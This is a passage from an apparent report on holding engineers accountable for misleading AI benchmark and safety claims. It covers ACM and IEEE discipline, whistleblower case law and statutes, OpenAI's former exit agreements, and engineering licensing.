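The colleague can't accuse the company, because companies aren't members, and can't easily accuse the chief executive who wanted the sentence unless that person belongs to ACM. If the evaluator isn't a member either, the complaint probably can't proceed. The 2022 rules give the accused the privileges in the policy "only" when the accused is a member, which suggests that ACM might consider a complaint against a nonmember. But the procedure as a whole is for complaints about members, and ACM has little to take away from anyone else.

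If the evaluator joined ACM as a student and has kept up the membership, ACM can discipline the evaluator but no one else at the company, because no one else there is a member.

#### The deadline

A complaint filed in September would come about 240 days after the release, past the 180-day limit in the 2022 rules. The chair can still accept it, and there is a fair argument for doing so, because people outside a company often learn of a false claim months later. The colleague could also argue that the evaluator had a continuing duty to disclose the model's limitations and breached it each day the card stayed uncorrected. The rules don't specify whether a continuing breach restarts the 180-day period.

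The 180-day deadline suits a conference, where the victim usually knows at once what happened, better than an AI release, where the evidence may stay secret until an employee leaves. Some deadline is still useful, because memories fade and an engineer shouldn't have to defend a forgotten spreadsheet ten years later.

#### Getting the evidence

The company has the logs that would settle the matter. ACM's investigators can interview people and read what the parties and witnesses give them, but they can't compel the company to hand over anything. The evaluator may be willing to explain but barred from doing so by a confidentiality agreement, and the colleague may be under a similar one.

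ACM could still reach a finding on testimony alone. If three former employees independently remembered the 14 failures, a violation might well seem more likely than not. If only one did and the evaluator denied it, it would be difficult to get three-quarters of the Council to agree.

A current employee would have a further reason to hesitate, because the evaluator receives a copy of the complaint and may be able to guess who wrote it even if it is unsigned. ACM treats retaliation against a good-faith complainant as inconsistent with its code, and the victim can file another complaint, but again this would deter only ACM members.

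ACM also asks everyone involved to keep the proceedings confidential and to delete or destroy their documents about the case when it ends. That probably wouldn't prevent the colleague from telling a regulator what the logs contained, because the confidentiality applies to ACM's proceeding. But the rules are worded broadly enough that the colleague should get legal advice before filing and keep anything a court or regulator might need.

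#### Waiting for the government

ACM can decline or postpone a complaint if another organisation has a more substantial interest in it, or if it is the subject of legal action or a government investigation. An important false safety claim is likely to lead to both legal action and an investigation. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. If the FTC were also investigating the invented developer, ACM could wait until that investigation ended.

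Waiting would be sensible in many cases, because a government agency can demand the logs and ACM can't. It would also avoid having two bodies question the same witnesses. But it makes ACM least likely to act promptly on the most serious claims. An investigation may last for years and end in a settlement in which the company admits nothing, like the one Pieces Technologies reached in Texas. ACM would then have to decide an old complaint with little more evidence than it had at the start.

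#### The penalty

If ACM accepts the complaint at once and every step takes its allotted time, the inquiry takes six months, the hearing requires at least 30 days' notice, and the appeal takes up to 90 days. The decision would come about ten months after the complaint, in July, which is a year and a half after the release. The company may have replaced the model by then. The new subcommittees could be quicker, but publication cases still average 7.7 months.

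An evaluator expelled from ACM can keep working, because engineers in the AI industry don't need to be members to do their jobs. A ban from ACM's publications would matter more to a researcher, although two of the main machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, are not ACM events. ACM records sanctions in a database that conference chairs and other leaders can check before giving someone a role. In its first year or so, they made close to 400,000 queries, and none found anyone trying to take a role that a sanction barred. ACM took this as good evidence that people comply. The database works well, but only for keeping people out of ACM's own activities.

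Telling a member's employer can be a heavier penalty than any of these. ACM notified the employers of some members of the group involved in the Li investigation, and a draft policy in the 2023 article would have allowed it to do so in other serious cases. That is a threat to a professor who has hidden misconduct from a university. But the evaluator's employer published the false sentence itself, so it would learn little from an ACM letter.

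The sentence might stay online, because ACM has no power over a company's system card. ACM states that it can address violations of its policies but can't redress harm to individuals. The most useful outcome may be for the evaluator to agree, in step 3, to ask the company in writing for a correction. The rules don't prevent ACM from proposing this, and it would do more for the model's users than an expulsion.

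### What actuaries do differently

Some professional bodies do supervise members' work for employers. Actuaries calculate the cost of future risks for insurers and pension funds, and many work for the companies that depend on their figures. These actuaries are in much the same position as an AI evaluator whose employer wants to sell the model.

The code of conduct for US actuaries applies to professional services for a "principal", defined as a client or an employer. Precept 8 requires an actuary to take reasonable steps to ensure that nobody uses those services to mislead others, so it directly covers cases where a marketer bases a misleading claim on a true number. The SE Code covers such cases only through a combination of several clauses.

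The Actuarial Board for Counseling and Discipline investigates complaints and can counsel an actuary privately or recommend a penalty to the organisations the actuary belongs to. Its *Annual Reports* include statistics on the cases it has considered and the types of complaint it has received for every year from 2004 to 2025. ACM's publications board publishes similar statistics. COPE has published only rough averages for complaints under the ACM Code, so outsiders can't tell whether it has ever received one about a product.

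Actuaries also face public penalties. The American Academy of Actuaries announced in *Academy Issues Discipline Notice* that it had expelled a member in September 2015 for materially failing to comply with Precept 1, which requires honesty, integrity and competence. One expulsion under such a broad rule is little evidence of how the profession treats misleading estimates. But expulsion can end part of an actuary's practice, because US insurers must file a yearly opinion on their reserves from a qualified actuary, and academy membership is the usual way to qualify.

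That link between membership and work is the biggest difference from computing, and ACM can't create it alone. Actuaries also have detailed written standards of practice, so a disciplinary panel can compare a calculation with an agreed method. A panel judging whether 400 test questions were enough for a safety claim would have no such standard to apply.

A computing society can supervise ordinary work to some extent. The Australian Computer Society (ACS) lets anyone complain about a member, and its *Professional Ethics, Conduct and Complaints* states that the procedure makes members accountable for their "professional service delivery". The ACS refers substantiated complaints to a disciplinary committee that can impose sanctions. A customer who received a badly tested system from an ACS member can therefore complain to the society, though the worst penalty is again loss of membership.

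### Is punishment the purpose?

People who run these disciplinary systems could fairly object that expulsions are the wrong measure of their work. The charter of COPE, ACM's ethics committee, begins with education, which includes promoting the ACM Code and answering questions about it. IEEE describes much of its ethics committee's work as preventive, because it believes most ethical failures come from ignorance of one's obligations or from pressure that engineers aren't prepared to resist. When Gotterbarn and Wolf criticised vendors who won't show their tests, they did so in a public talk on how to use the ACM Code against such vendors' claims, and they accused no member of a violation.

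ACM wants most people who break its rules to "learn their lesson" and go back to contributing. This humane policy fits the typical case of a bad marketing number fairly well, because an engineer who approved "up to 91%" under deadline pressure probably needs a conversation more than a formal disciplinary process.

Confidentiality may also hide relevant cases. COPE normally can't comment on its cases, and it announced the Li decision only because the Council told it to. ACM publicly named one person from the group that manipulated peer review in that affair and sanctioned the others without identifying them. The committee also does more work than its public record shows. In the year to June 2024, it listed one ordinary meeting and "dozens" about complaints under the ACM Code and the harassment policy. One or more of those complaints could have concerned a product.

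There are good reasons for the secrecy. A law firm that reviewed ACM's draft disclosure policy warned that "the risk of a defamation claim is significant", even though the draft didn't require ACM to name people publicly. ACM had already spent more than $125,000 on legal and investigative fees in the second half of 2022. And in its experience, just the news that someone is under suspicion can damage their career.

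The reply refutes the claim that the societies do nothing, but it is a weaker defence of their record on product claims. With 2 to 5 investigations a year, there can't have been many hidden cases about products, even if they made up a good share of the total. Secret discipline also can't deter engineers who never hear of it, or teach them what is prohibited. Publishing an anonymous summary would avoid most of the legal risk. ACM already does this for plagiarism, with a few sentences on the facts and the penalty. A similar summary of a case about a misleading benchmark score would teach engineers more than another general appeal to honesty.

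### Reaching people who never joined

Wolf and Flick have run COPE's project on non-members since June 2023, and their 2024 paper presents some options for addressing the membership problem. They estimate that ACM and the IEEE Computer Society together represent at most half a million computing professionals worldwide, and they doubt that many of the IEEE members among them know that a code applies to them.

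ACM and IEEE could apply their codes to everyone who publishes in their journals. Authors would learn about the codes, and either society could punish a violation with a publication ban, which academics would take seriously. Wolf and Flick acknowledge that this would reach only some computing professionals, and it would miss most of the people who write launch posts. It might also lead a developer to publish its results on its own website, without peer review.

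More societies could also adopt the ACM Code. IFIP has done so, and in June 2024 COPE began working with BCS, the British computing society, on its possible adoption. Adoption gives more professionals the same written standard, which would help engineers who change jobs or countries. Each society would still have to discipline its own members, and no society could discipline engineers who don't belong to one.

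Most deployment claims really come from companies, so a code that applied to companies would address their source. Wolf and Flick themselves raise the difficulties, using the example of an ACM investigation into YouTube's recommendation system. They ask who would conduct the interviews and what sanction would be reasonable. ACM could publicly criticise a product, but large technology companies give money and other support to its conferences and might retaliate. ACM might also treat companies that fund its conferences more leniently.

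One suggestion is to praise good companies instead of shaming bad ones. IEEE-CS has a corporate membership programme, and a society could require corporate members to commit to high ethical standards, then name those whose practices it had verified. For AI claims, the practice could be publishing every run behind a headline score. Companies would have a reason to cooperate, and the society would not need the power to punish them. However, the praise would be unsupported unless the verification was thorough, and a developer with something to hide could avoid scrutiny by not applying.

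Both praise and punishment require someone to find out what happened inside the company. Wolf and Flick ask whether employees could speak to investigators "without fear of retribution from their employer". ACM can promise to expel a member who retaliates, but it has no power to reinstate an engineer who loses their job.

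## What protects an engineer who refuses to support a claim?

Neither IEEE nor ACM can reinstate a dismissed engineer, but IEEE has at times tried to help. It once argued in court that an employer breaks its contract with an engineer by dismissing them for protecting the public, and it briefly ran an ethics hotline for members.

Much of this history comes from people who want IEEE to do more. The most persistent is Walter Elden, a retired engineer who has campaigned since the 1970s. *A Passionate Proponent of Professional Ethics for Engineers*, a profile in IEEE's magazine *Spectrum*, lists a forced resignation among the events that drew him to the cause. IEEE's documents support the outline of his account, but some of the dates he and his allies give conflict.

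### Three engineers at BART

In 1972 three engineers at Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART), the rail system around San Francisco, found safety problems in the design of its automatic train control. Elden tells the story in IEEE Spectrum's *IEEE Ethics*. The engineers told their supervisor and, when that got no result, went to upper management. BART fired them, and they sued.

An IEEE committee on the social implications of technology investigated and took their side. In March 1974 it voted unanimously that IEEE should intervene in the case and set up permanent ways to help engineers in the same position. It suggested mediation, formal investigations with published findings, litigation, and public condemnation of unfair employers.

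Early in 1975 IEEE's lawyers filed an amicus curiae brief, which gives a court the views of an outsider to the case. According to the campaigners' timeline, IEEE Spectrum's *Key Milestones Missing From an Ethics Support Timeline on The Institute*, the lawyers asked the court to rule that the jury could hear evidence about professional ethics. They also asked it to rule that an engineer's employment contract includes an unwritten promise to protect public safety, so an employer that dismisses an engineer for keeping that promise breaches the contract.

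The brief's second argument, an ambitious one, was that an engineer's professional duty formed part of the employment contract. In most of the United States, employment is "at will", which means that an employer can dismiss a worker for any reason or none unless a contract or law prevents it. An employer could reply that it had never agreed to such a term. The timing also weakened the argument, because IEEE had modernized its code only in 1974, two years after the firings. According to an IEEE history page, the brief was written without knowledge of a 1950 revision that had incorporated a set of engineering canons into an older code.

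The case settled before the court ruled on the argument, so it set no precedent for later engineers to cite. Elden credits the brief with the settlement. That is possible, but defendants settle for many reasons.

### Edgerton and Castro

The BART case led to a dispute about what IEEE's code was for. According to the campaigners' timeline, members of the Board of Directors wanted only to discipline people who broke the code, while the society's US branch also wanted to support people who lost their jobs for following it. The two sides compromised in 1978 on a Member Conduct Committee that would do both.

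The committee's first support case is the closest of the three to an AI engineer's position. Virginia Edgerton was responsible for a computer program in New York City's new police dispatch system. She wrote a memorandum warning that the program might slow the response to emergency calls, and lost her job. The Board agreed to support her in 1978 or 1979, depending on the account. The citation for an award she received from an IEEE society refers to "possible degradation" of response times, so the society honored her for warning of a risk, without waiting for proof of harm. But the committee left it to the older committee on social implications to publicize IEEE's support, and such support is unlikely to deter an employer that never hears of it.

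Salvador Castro found a design defect in one of his company's infant incubators. The company refused to fix it and fired him. His award citation says he reported the product to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) "at the cost of his job". He asked IEEE for help through its hotline, apparently in 1998. A volunteer who was a medical engineer met him and judged that the request had merit. The Board voted to enter his case when it reached the courts.

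IEEE may never have done so. Its history page, from 2003 or later, says the BART brief was still the only one it had filed, although it had approved filing several others once their cases reached the right stage. In the later *IEEE'S Engineers and Technologists Need Their Own Professional Society*, Elden says he believes Edgerton and Castro are the only people IEEE has supported since it set up the committee in 1978. Even if he has missed a few, an engineer could not have counted on this help.

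### The hotline closes

The hotline that Castro used began as official policy. In November 1994 the Board endorsed a report that recommended a hotline and a fund for engineers in difficulty, according to Stephen Unger's account in T&S Magazine. Unger, a computer scientist at Columbia University, had led the work on the BART case and later chaired IEEE's ethics committee. The fund never started, but the hotline opened in 1996, with volunteers taking questions in their own specialties at no cost to IEEE.

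IEEE's Executive Committee closed the hotline within about two years. Unger wrote that it acted on "what appear to be unsubstantiated grounds", gave the ethics committee no chance to present its case, and rejected its own task force's advice to reopen the service. By his account, he had to leave the room while IEEE's attorney gave an opinion, and IEEE refused to give him a copy of the task force's report. This is only Unger's side, and he had just lost the argument. The campaigners say IEEE has never published its reasons.

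Some of the likely reasons are respectable. An engineer could lose their job by following a volunteer's bad advice over the phone, and IEEE could be sued. Investigating a dispute inside a company is expensive, and IEEE might hear only one side. IEEE also has to avoid acting like a trade union. Charles Turner, one of the campaigners and a former chair of the conduct committee, repeatedly warned his colleagues to stay away from anything resembling collective bargaining, which IEEE's constitution prohibits. These are reasons for clear limits and good legal advice, but they don't explain why the task force's report had to be secret.

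In 1998 Wally Read, a former IEEE president, told the conduct committee that he did not think IEEE should get involved in ethics disputes between employees and employers. His view became the working practice in the early 2000s. In 2005 IEEE wrote it into the operations manual of the EMCC, which had taken over the conduct committee's work.

IEEE left the offer of support in its higher rules. The January 2017 edition of its policies still had a full procedure for members who wanted help. They had to send a notarized request within two years of the incident, identifying the parts of the IEEE Code involved and enclosing their evidence. The committee then had 120 days to report. A member who read the policies would have thought support was available, but under its manual, the committee was supposed to stay out of the dispute.

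### What the 2017 vote changed

Elden noticed the contradiction in 2015 and wrote to IEEE's leaders to argue that the policies should override the manual. In 2017 Karen Bartleson, then IEEE's president, referred the question to a committee on ethics programs. Elden's group asked that committee to remove the restrictions and make the EMCC "ProActive" in giving advice and support, according to a working draft on ETHW, a history site for engineering and technology. In November 2017 the Board agreed to restore both services, according to *IEEE's Concerned Ethics Volunteers CEV*, Elden's ETHW page about the group.

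It is less clear whether the services returned. More than 20 years after the hotline closed, Elden wrote in IEEE Spectrum that members were still in the "dark period" without support. He later gave 2022 as the year support resumed, but in the same document he complained that the Board was "refusing to implement" what the bylaws allowed. The best reading is probably that the Board lifted the ban in 2017 and then did little for several years.

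IEEE promises engineers little protection in its rules. Its bylaws, as revised to April 2021, state that it "may offer support" to engineers whose adherence to the IEEE Code puts their livelihood at risk (IEEE, 2022). The EMCC investigates first, and the Board then decides whether to help. The Board can publish findings or comments in the engineer's favor, and IEEE can take part in a court case on questions of ethical principle. The EMCC can't advise anyone about a misconduct complaint, except to explain how to file one. IEEE's summary of the EMCC's work only briefly mentions protection for members.

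Suppose the engineer who refused to approve the Larkspur announcement belongs to IEEE and loses their job. They can apply for support, but they should see an employment lawyer first, because legal deadlines will keep running while the committee investigates. IEEE could be most useful if the case raises a new legal question. Under its 2017 policy on court briefs, IEEE considers whether a case could produce a legal rule that materially affects its members, the profession or the public good, and whether it has knowledge that would help the court. A case about an engineer's right to refuse a misleading safety claim would meet both tests. But IEEE typically takes no position on disputed facts, and many dismissal cases depend on them. For example, the two sides may disagree about whether the company fired the engineer for the refusal or for poor work.

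### A doctor, a drug and a code of ethics

Courts in many US states have since accepted a narrower argument similar to the one IEEE made for the BART engineers. Under the public-policy exception, an employer may not dismiss a worker, even an at-will one, for a reason that violates a clear public policy. Common examples are firing someone for serving on a jury or for refusing to commit perjury.

In *Pierce v. Ortho Pharmaceutical Corp.* (1980), a central question before the Supreme Court of New Jersey was whether a professional code can express such a policy. Grace Pierce directed research on therapeutic drugs at Ortho and was the only physician on a team developing a liquid diarrhea medicine for infants, children and elderly people. The formula contained saccharin, a sweetener whose safety was then in dispute. The whole team first agreed that the formula was unsuitable for the United States.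 An alternative with less saccharin might have been ready in about three months. Apparently after a directive from the marketing division, everyone except Pierce decided to go ahead with the original formula.

Pierce objected in writing and told her supervisor that continuing would violate her understanding of the Hippocratic oath. He took her off the project. After a meeting in which she understood that Ortho would demote her, she resigned and sued. For the appeal, the court assumed that Ortho had ended her employment solely because of the dispute.

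The court adopted the public-policy exception and said that a professional code of ethics may "in certain instances" express public policy. It added that a code serving only the profession's own interests probably would not be enough. It also quoted a law review article about an engineer whose employer threatens to fire him "unless he falsifies his data or conclusions". An evaluator whose manager demands a better benchmark score is in a very similar position.

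But Pierce lost. The oath's general promise to do no harm did not specifically forbid research that could not reach patients without FDA approval, which Ortho had not yet sought. Pierce had called saccharin controversial but had not claimed it was harmful, and she had accepted that her supervisor was entitled to his opinion. The court saw a disagreement between doctors and thought that "chaos would result" if any one of them could stop a project on grounds of conscience.

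Justice Pashman, who dissented, agreed with the rule but thought Pierce should have had a trial. He pointed to more detailed codes, including the Declaration of Helsinki on medical experiments and the American Medical Association's guidelines, that tell doctors not to expose research subjects to unreasonable risks. The majority answered that Pierce hadn't relied on them. A general appeal to conscience did not work even for a doctor, so an engineer who refuses to approve a claim should identify the clause it breaks and explain why in writing at the time.

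### Cases about misleading information

The court in *Pierce* also reviewed an earlier case, *Percival v. General Motors*, which is a worse precedent for engineers than *Pierce* itself. The employee said General Motors had fired him for trying to correct false impressions it had given to business associates, and for urging management to correct misleading information it had given to the public. A federal court in Missouri found no clear public policy at stake and ruled for General Motors without a trial. The appeals court agreed in 1976 and stressed that employers need wide latitude to run their businesses.

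Percival raised the problem with the people responsible, which is roughly what clause 6.12 of the SE Code recommends. But the court decided his case before many states had developed the exception, and courts can dismiss a general wish for corporate honesty more easily than a specific law. In West Virginia, a bank employee who pressed his employer to obey consumer credit laws won the right to sue because those laws established a clear policy of protecting consumers. A Michigan court accepted that refusing to alter pollution reports could be grounds for a claim, but that employee lost because he didn't contest evidence that his employer had demoted him for insubordination.

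A Pennsylvania court refused to protect a steel salesman who told management that a new product was dangerous, partly because he wasn't qualified to make technical judgments. An engineer who ran the tests is in a stronger position. The result also depends heavily on the state. Alabama's courts declined to adopt the exception even for a hospital employee who said her employer fired her for refusing to falsify medical records.

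### Whose conduct does the code govern?

Two later decisions show how much the source of a code matters. In *Rocky Mountain Hospital v. Mariani* (1996), a certified public accountant at a health insurer lost her job after complaining about accounting she believed was misleading. The Colorado Supreme Court allowed her to rely on her profession's rules of conduct. Under its ruling, a code must serve the public interest and not merely the profession's, give a clear direction to act or not to act, and concern more than technical matters. A court must also weigh the public interest against the employer's need to make legitimate business decisions.

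The SE Code would do fairly well on the first of these tests, since its preamble puts the public's safety before loyalty to an employer. Clause 6.07 also directs engineers to avoid misleading claims, although the company would point to the words "as appropriate". The biggest difference is that a state board issued the accountant's rules under powers from the legislature, and she could have lost her licence for breaking them. Two private societies wrote the SE Code, and most AI engineers are not licensed.

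New Jersey's Supreme Court took a stricter approach in *Hitesman v. Bridgeway* (2014). A nurse at a nursing home, worried about infections among the residents, contacted government agencies and a television reporter. After the home dismissed him, he sued under the state's whistleblower law, relying partly on the American Nurses Association's code of ethics. The court rejected his claim because the code governed nurses and did not set a standard for the nursing home's conduct. Under this law, an employee who relies on a code or a public policy has to identify one that applies to what the employer did.

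That reasoning weakens the position of anyone relying on the SE Code, because its clauses cover the conduct of engineers and their managers, and the company that publishes the launch post never agreed to them. An engineer could try to overcome this if the company had adopted the SE Code as its own policy or written it into contracts, as Gotterbarn said some employers had begun to do. Even then the engineer might still lose, as the nurse did despite also relying on his employer's own code of conduct.

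### An engineer dismissed in New Jersey

Suppose Larkspur's developer is in New Jersey and dismisses the engineer for refusing to approve the statement that the model is reliable enough for use in doctors' offices. Under *Pierce*, the engineer has some advantages that Pierce lacked. The SE Code's clauses on testing and public claims are much more specific than the Hippocratic oath. Doctors judged four of the model's answers dangerous, so the risk is more than a controversy. And the danger is closer, because Ortho could not test its drug on people without the FDA's permission, while a launch post can reach doctors within minutes. (The developer may need a regulator's clearance for some medical uses, and if it already had clearance, its defense would be stronger.)

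The company would argue that this was an ordinary disagreement about evidence. Its other experts might think that 396 acceptable answers out of 400 were enough, and under *Pierce* one employee can't overrule them. This would be a serious defense if the company had looked at all the results and reached an honest view. It would be much weaker if a manager who knew about the other three runs had told the engineer to call 91% the typical score, because that is closer to falsifying a conclusion than to disagreeing about one.

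The engineer would do better to rely on a law that binds the company. New Jersey's whistleblower statute, the Conscientious Employee Protection Act, protects employees who object to or refuse to take part in activity they reasonably believe is illegal or fraudulent, and it expressly covers deception of customers, patients and investors. Under such a statute, the engineer doesn't have to prove that the SE Code is public policy. The code can still help show that the engineer's belief was reasonable, because it states what competent people in the field regard as misleading.

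If the engineer won an ordinary claim under *Pierce*, the remedy would usually be money. The court allowed employees to sue for breach of contract, for a civil wrong (a tort), or for both. A tort claim is the more serious threat to an employer because it can bring punitive damages in a suitable case.

### The same dismissal in California

California's courts have mostly ruled out professional codes as a basis for wrongful-discharge claims. In *Gantt v. Sentry Insurance* (1992), the state's Supreme Court required the public policy behind such a claim to rest on a constitution or a statute, so that judges would not substitute their own views of good policy. In *Green v. Ralee Engineering* (1998), it also accepted regulations that carry out a statute's purposes.

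*Green* is still encouraging for engineers. The employee, a quality-control inspector at an aircraft parts maker, complained to management that the company was shipping parts that had failed inspection, and he later lost his job. The court let him rely on federal aviation safety regulations. An AI evaluator who complains that a model failed its safety tests before release is in much the same position, except that AI has few regulations as detailed as those for aircraft.

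A Californian engineer who cited only clause 6.07 would therefore probably lose. One who also cited the state's laws against false advertising would have a much better argument, because those laws apply to the company and protect the public. The engineer doesn't need to know the statute by heart when objecting, but an email that says "this would mislead the doctors who buy it" is more useful than one that says "I'm not comfortable with this", because it describes something the law forbids.

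### Which disclosures do whistleblower laws cover?

Whistleblower statutes can protect an engineer without a debate about public policy, but each covers only certain people and certain reports. These are the main ones for a claim about an AI system:

| Law | Who it protects | What the report must concern | Who can receive it | Does a misleading capability claim qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey's whistleblower act | Employees | Activity they reasonably believe is illegal or fraudulent, including deception of customers | A supervisor, or a public body, usually after written notice to a supervisor | Probably, if it could deceive customers |
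| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | Employees | A suspected breach of a statute, rule or regulation | A government agency, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct it | Yes, if there is reason to think it breaks a law, such as one on advertising |
| California's SB 53 | Employees of frontier developers who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | The state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate | Usually not |
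| US Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Employees of publicly traded companies and some of their contractors | Suspected securities fraud and certain other frauds | A federal agency, Congress, or a superior | Yes, if the employee reasonably believes it is part of such a fraud |
| EU whistleblower directive | Workers, including contractors, applicants and former staff | Breaches of listed EU laws, including those on consumer protection and product safety | An internal channel or a public authority, and the public in limited cases | Yes, if it breaches EU consumer law |

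California's general whistleblower law is broader than SB 53, the state's 2025 act on frontier AI, for most disputes about marketing. It covers any employee and any law, and an engineer who reports a problem needs only reasonable cause to believe that the company is breaking the law. It also protects an engineer who refuses to take part, but the wording is stricter and requires that taking part "would result in" a violation. An engineer who is unsure of the law is therefore safer reporting the concern to a superior as well as refusing to sign. If the engineer shows that the report contributed to the dismissal, the employer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the engineer anyway.

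SB 53's employee provisions, in force since January 2026, are aimed at much rarer dangers. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. A medical AI assistant that gives one dangerous answer in a hundred could hurt many people, but it wouldn't fit the definition because it would hurt them in separate incidents.

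A false benchmark score doesn't qualify under SB 53 either. A false safety claim might, because the act prohibits certain false statements about catastrophic risk, and covered employees can report violations. An evaluator who tests whether a model helps with biological weapons is protected when reporting such a statement in the system card, but a communications engineer who spots the same statement may have to rely on the general law because their job doesn't involve managing catastrophic risks.

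The act also requires large frontier developers to provide an internal channel for anonymous reports, give the person who made the report monthly updates, and pass reports on to their officers and directors. An evaluator on a team of four may still be identified, but the updates make it harder for a company to ignore a report.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley and a bipartisan group introduced in May 2025, would protect employees and contractors who report breaches of federal law or substantial dangers to public safety, public health or national security. It would also stop employers from using contracts to waive those protections. As introduced, the bill would protect someone who reported a dangerous model more clearly than someone who reported an exaggerated test score. An engineer should check whether it has become law before relying on it.

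European engineers have a wider choice of whom to tell. The EU's whistleblower directive covered consumer protection and product safety before the EU had an AI law, and since August 2026 it has also covered breaches of the AI Act. It protects people who had reasonable grounds to believe their information was true, even if they turn out to be wrong. They can go directly to a public authority. Going to the press is riskier, because the directive generally protects it only after the official channels have failed, or where there is an imminent danger to the public or a serious risk that those channels won't work. None of the American laws in the table lists newspapers as recipients.

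### OpenAI's exit agreements

An engineer who leaves over a claim may also have signed away the right to criticize it. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement that barred them from ever disparaging the company and from mentioning that the agreement existed. Those who refused risked losing vested equity, a stake in the company that they had already earned. The journalist Kelsey Piper revealed the terms in Vox that month. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left without signing, said the equity he expected to lose was worth most of his family's wealth.

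A non-disparagement clause can forbid true statements as well as false ones. A former evaluator who accurately said in public that a safety claim had too little testing behind it would still be disparaging the company. The SE Code would favor correcting the claim, but few people can be expected to give up most of their savings to do so. The secrecy made the problem worse, because outsiders couldn't tell whether silent former employees had no concerns or were bound by the clause.

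Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he hadn't known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Within days OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity, and released them from the non-disparagement terms unless the promise had been mutual. It also removed the terms from its standard exit papers. In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that other OpenAI agreements had discouraged staff from talking to regulators. The commission's rules already forbade companies to impede such reports, and SB 53 now bars frontier developers from using contracts to stop covered employees from making the disclosures it protects.

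These changes left ordinary duties of confidentiality in place. A former OpenAI engineer can now say that a safety claim seemed unsupported, but could still be sued for publishing the test logs that would prove it. Giving the logs to a regulator under one of the whistleblower laws is usually much safer.

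## Does any licence or court hold ML engineers to a professional standard?

Whistleblower laws and confidentiality agreements apply to engineers as employees. In older branches of engineering, the state also regulates them as professionals, and an engineer who vouches for safety without evidence can lose the right to practise. Machine-learning (ML) engineers rarely run that risk because few of them need a licence.

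### How a licence gives a code force

Texas created its engineering board in 1937, after an explosion at a school in New London killed nearly 300 students and teachers, according to the Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors. *The Texas Engineering Practice Act*, part of the state's Occupations Code, allows only licensed people to practise engineering or use the word "engineer" professionally. In such a system, a board adopts rules of conduct and can suspend or revoke the licence of anyone who breaks them.

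The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) is a voluntary body, but many state boards have rules similar to its own. Under NSPE's *Code of Ethics for Engineers*, professional reports must be truthful and include "all relevant and pertinent information", and they should show the date when they were current. Engineers must also avoid statements that omit a material fact. The claim "Larkspur scored 91%" would probably break that rule, because it omits three lower scores.

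Missouri's board applied its own standards after two walkways collapsed in the lobby of a Kansas City hotel in July 1981, killing 114 people. In *Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers & Land Surveyors* (1988), the Missouri Court of Appeals upheld the board's decision to revoke the licences of Daniel Duncan, the project engineer, and Jack Gillum, his supervisor. The steel fabricator had proposed hanging the lower walkway from the upper one instead of from the roof, which doubled the load on the upper walkway's connections. When an architect asked whether the new design was sound, Duncan said yes without having done the necessary calculations. The finished connections had 31% of the capacity that the building code required.

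The assurance counted as misconduct separately from the bad design. The commission that heard the case found that Duncan either knew the assurance was false or didn't know whether it was true, and the court held that making a claim without any basis for knowing if it was true was enough for discipline. An engineer who calls Larkspur reliable enough for doctors' offices when nobody has tested it there is making the same kind of claim.

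Duncan and Gillum argued that fabricators customarily designed such connections, but the court held that custom could not override a statute that made the engineer responsible. Gillum had not prepared the drawings, but he had put his seal on them, and under Missouri law the seal made him answerable for the whole project unless he disclaimed particular documents in writing. The court also said that both men could have been disciplined even if the walkways had never fallen. By the same reasoning, an ML engineer who publishes the best of 27 scores would not be able to defend the choice by saying that everyone in the industry does it or that nobody got hurt.

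Licensing boards aren't necessarily quick, however. Missouri's filed its complaint two and a half years after the collapse, and the appeal ended in 1988.

### Why US software engineers mostly have no licence

The Texas board voted in June 1998 to license software engineers, the first in the country to do so. *Texas Licensing of Software Engineers*, by a member of the board's advisory committee, describes the early results. A bill to halt the licensing died in committee in 1999, and the companies that opponents expected to leave the state apparently stayed. But by May 2002 only 44 people held a current licence with software as their specialty. Texas waived the exams for applicants with at least 12 or 16 years of experience, depending on their degree, so the exams can't have been the only deterrent.

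ACM opposed licensing software engineers. Its Council decided in May 1999, six months after approving the SE Code, that licensing was premature and would not make software more reliable. In June 2000 it withdrew from a joint committee with the IEEE Computer Society because the committee's work had become too closely tied to licensing. ACM (2002) gave two main reasons. A software engineer could get a licence only as a "Professional Engineer", which meant passing tests on subjects such as fluid mechanics and thermodynamics. The public would also take a licence as an assurance that its holder could produce consistently reliable software, and ACM thought the field knew too little to give that assurance. The second reason applies at least as well to language models.

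Most engineers would not have needed the licence anyway. The Texas act exempts companies and their full-time employees when they research, develop or design the company's own products, and it expressly counts computer software as a product. Larkspur's engineer could therefore do the whole job in Texas without a licence. The exemption doesn't cover people who offer engineering services to the public. If testing a model counts as engineering, an independent evaluator who sells safety tests might need a licence even though the developer's own testers do not. The act also allows the board to require a licensed engineer's seal on certain manufactured products when necessary for public safety. It is unclear whether that power extends to an AI model.

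A national software engineering exam was first offered in 2013, when six of the twelve people who took it passed. NCEES, the council that runs engineering exams for the state boards, decided in February 2018 to drop the exam after the April 2019 sitting because only 81 candidates had taken it in five sittings. In April 2017 it had 15 first-time candidates, while the chemical engineering exam had 317, according to NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018). Tim Miller, who directed exam services at NCEES, said people have little reason to take an exam if the boards aren't regulating the profession.

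His remark seems to conflict with *Licensing Professional Software Engineers*. In that paper, Laplante (2014), who chaired the committee that wrote the exam, wrote that 40 states had made a licence mandatory for "certain software engineers". Both claims can be right if the states required the licence for only a small group and seldom checked that its members had one.

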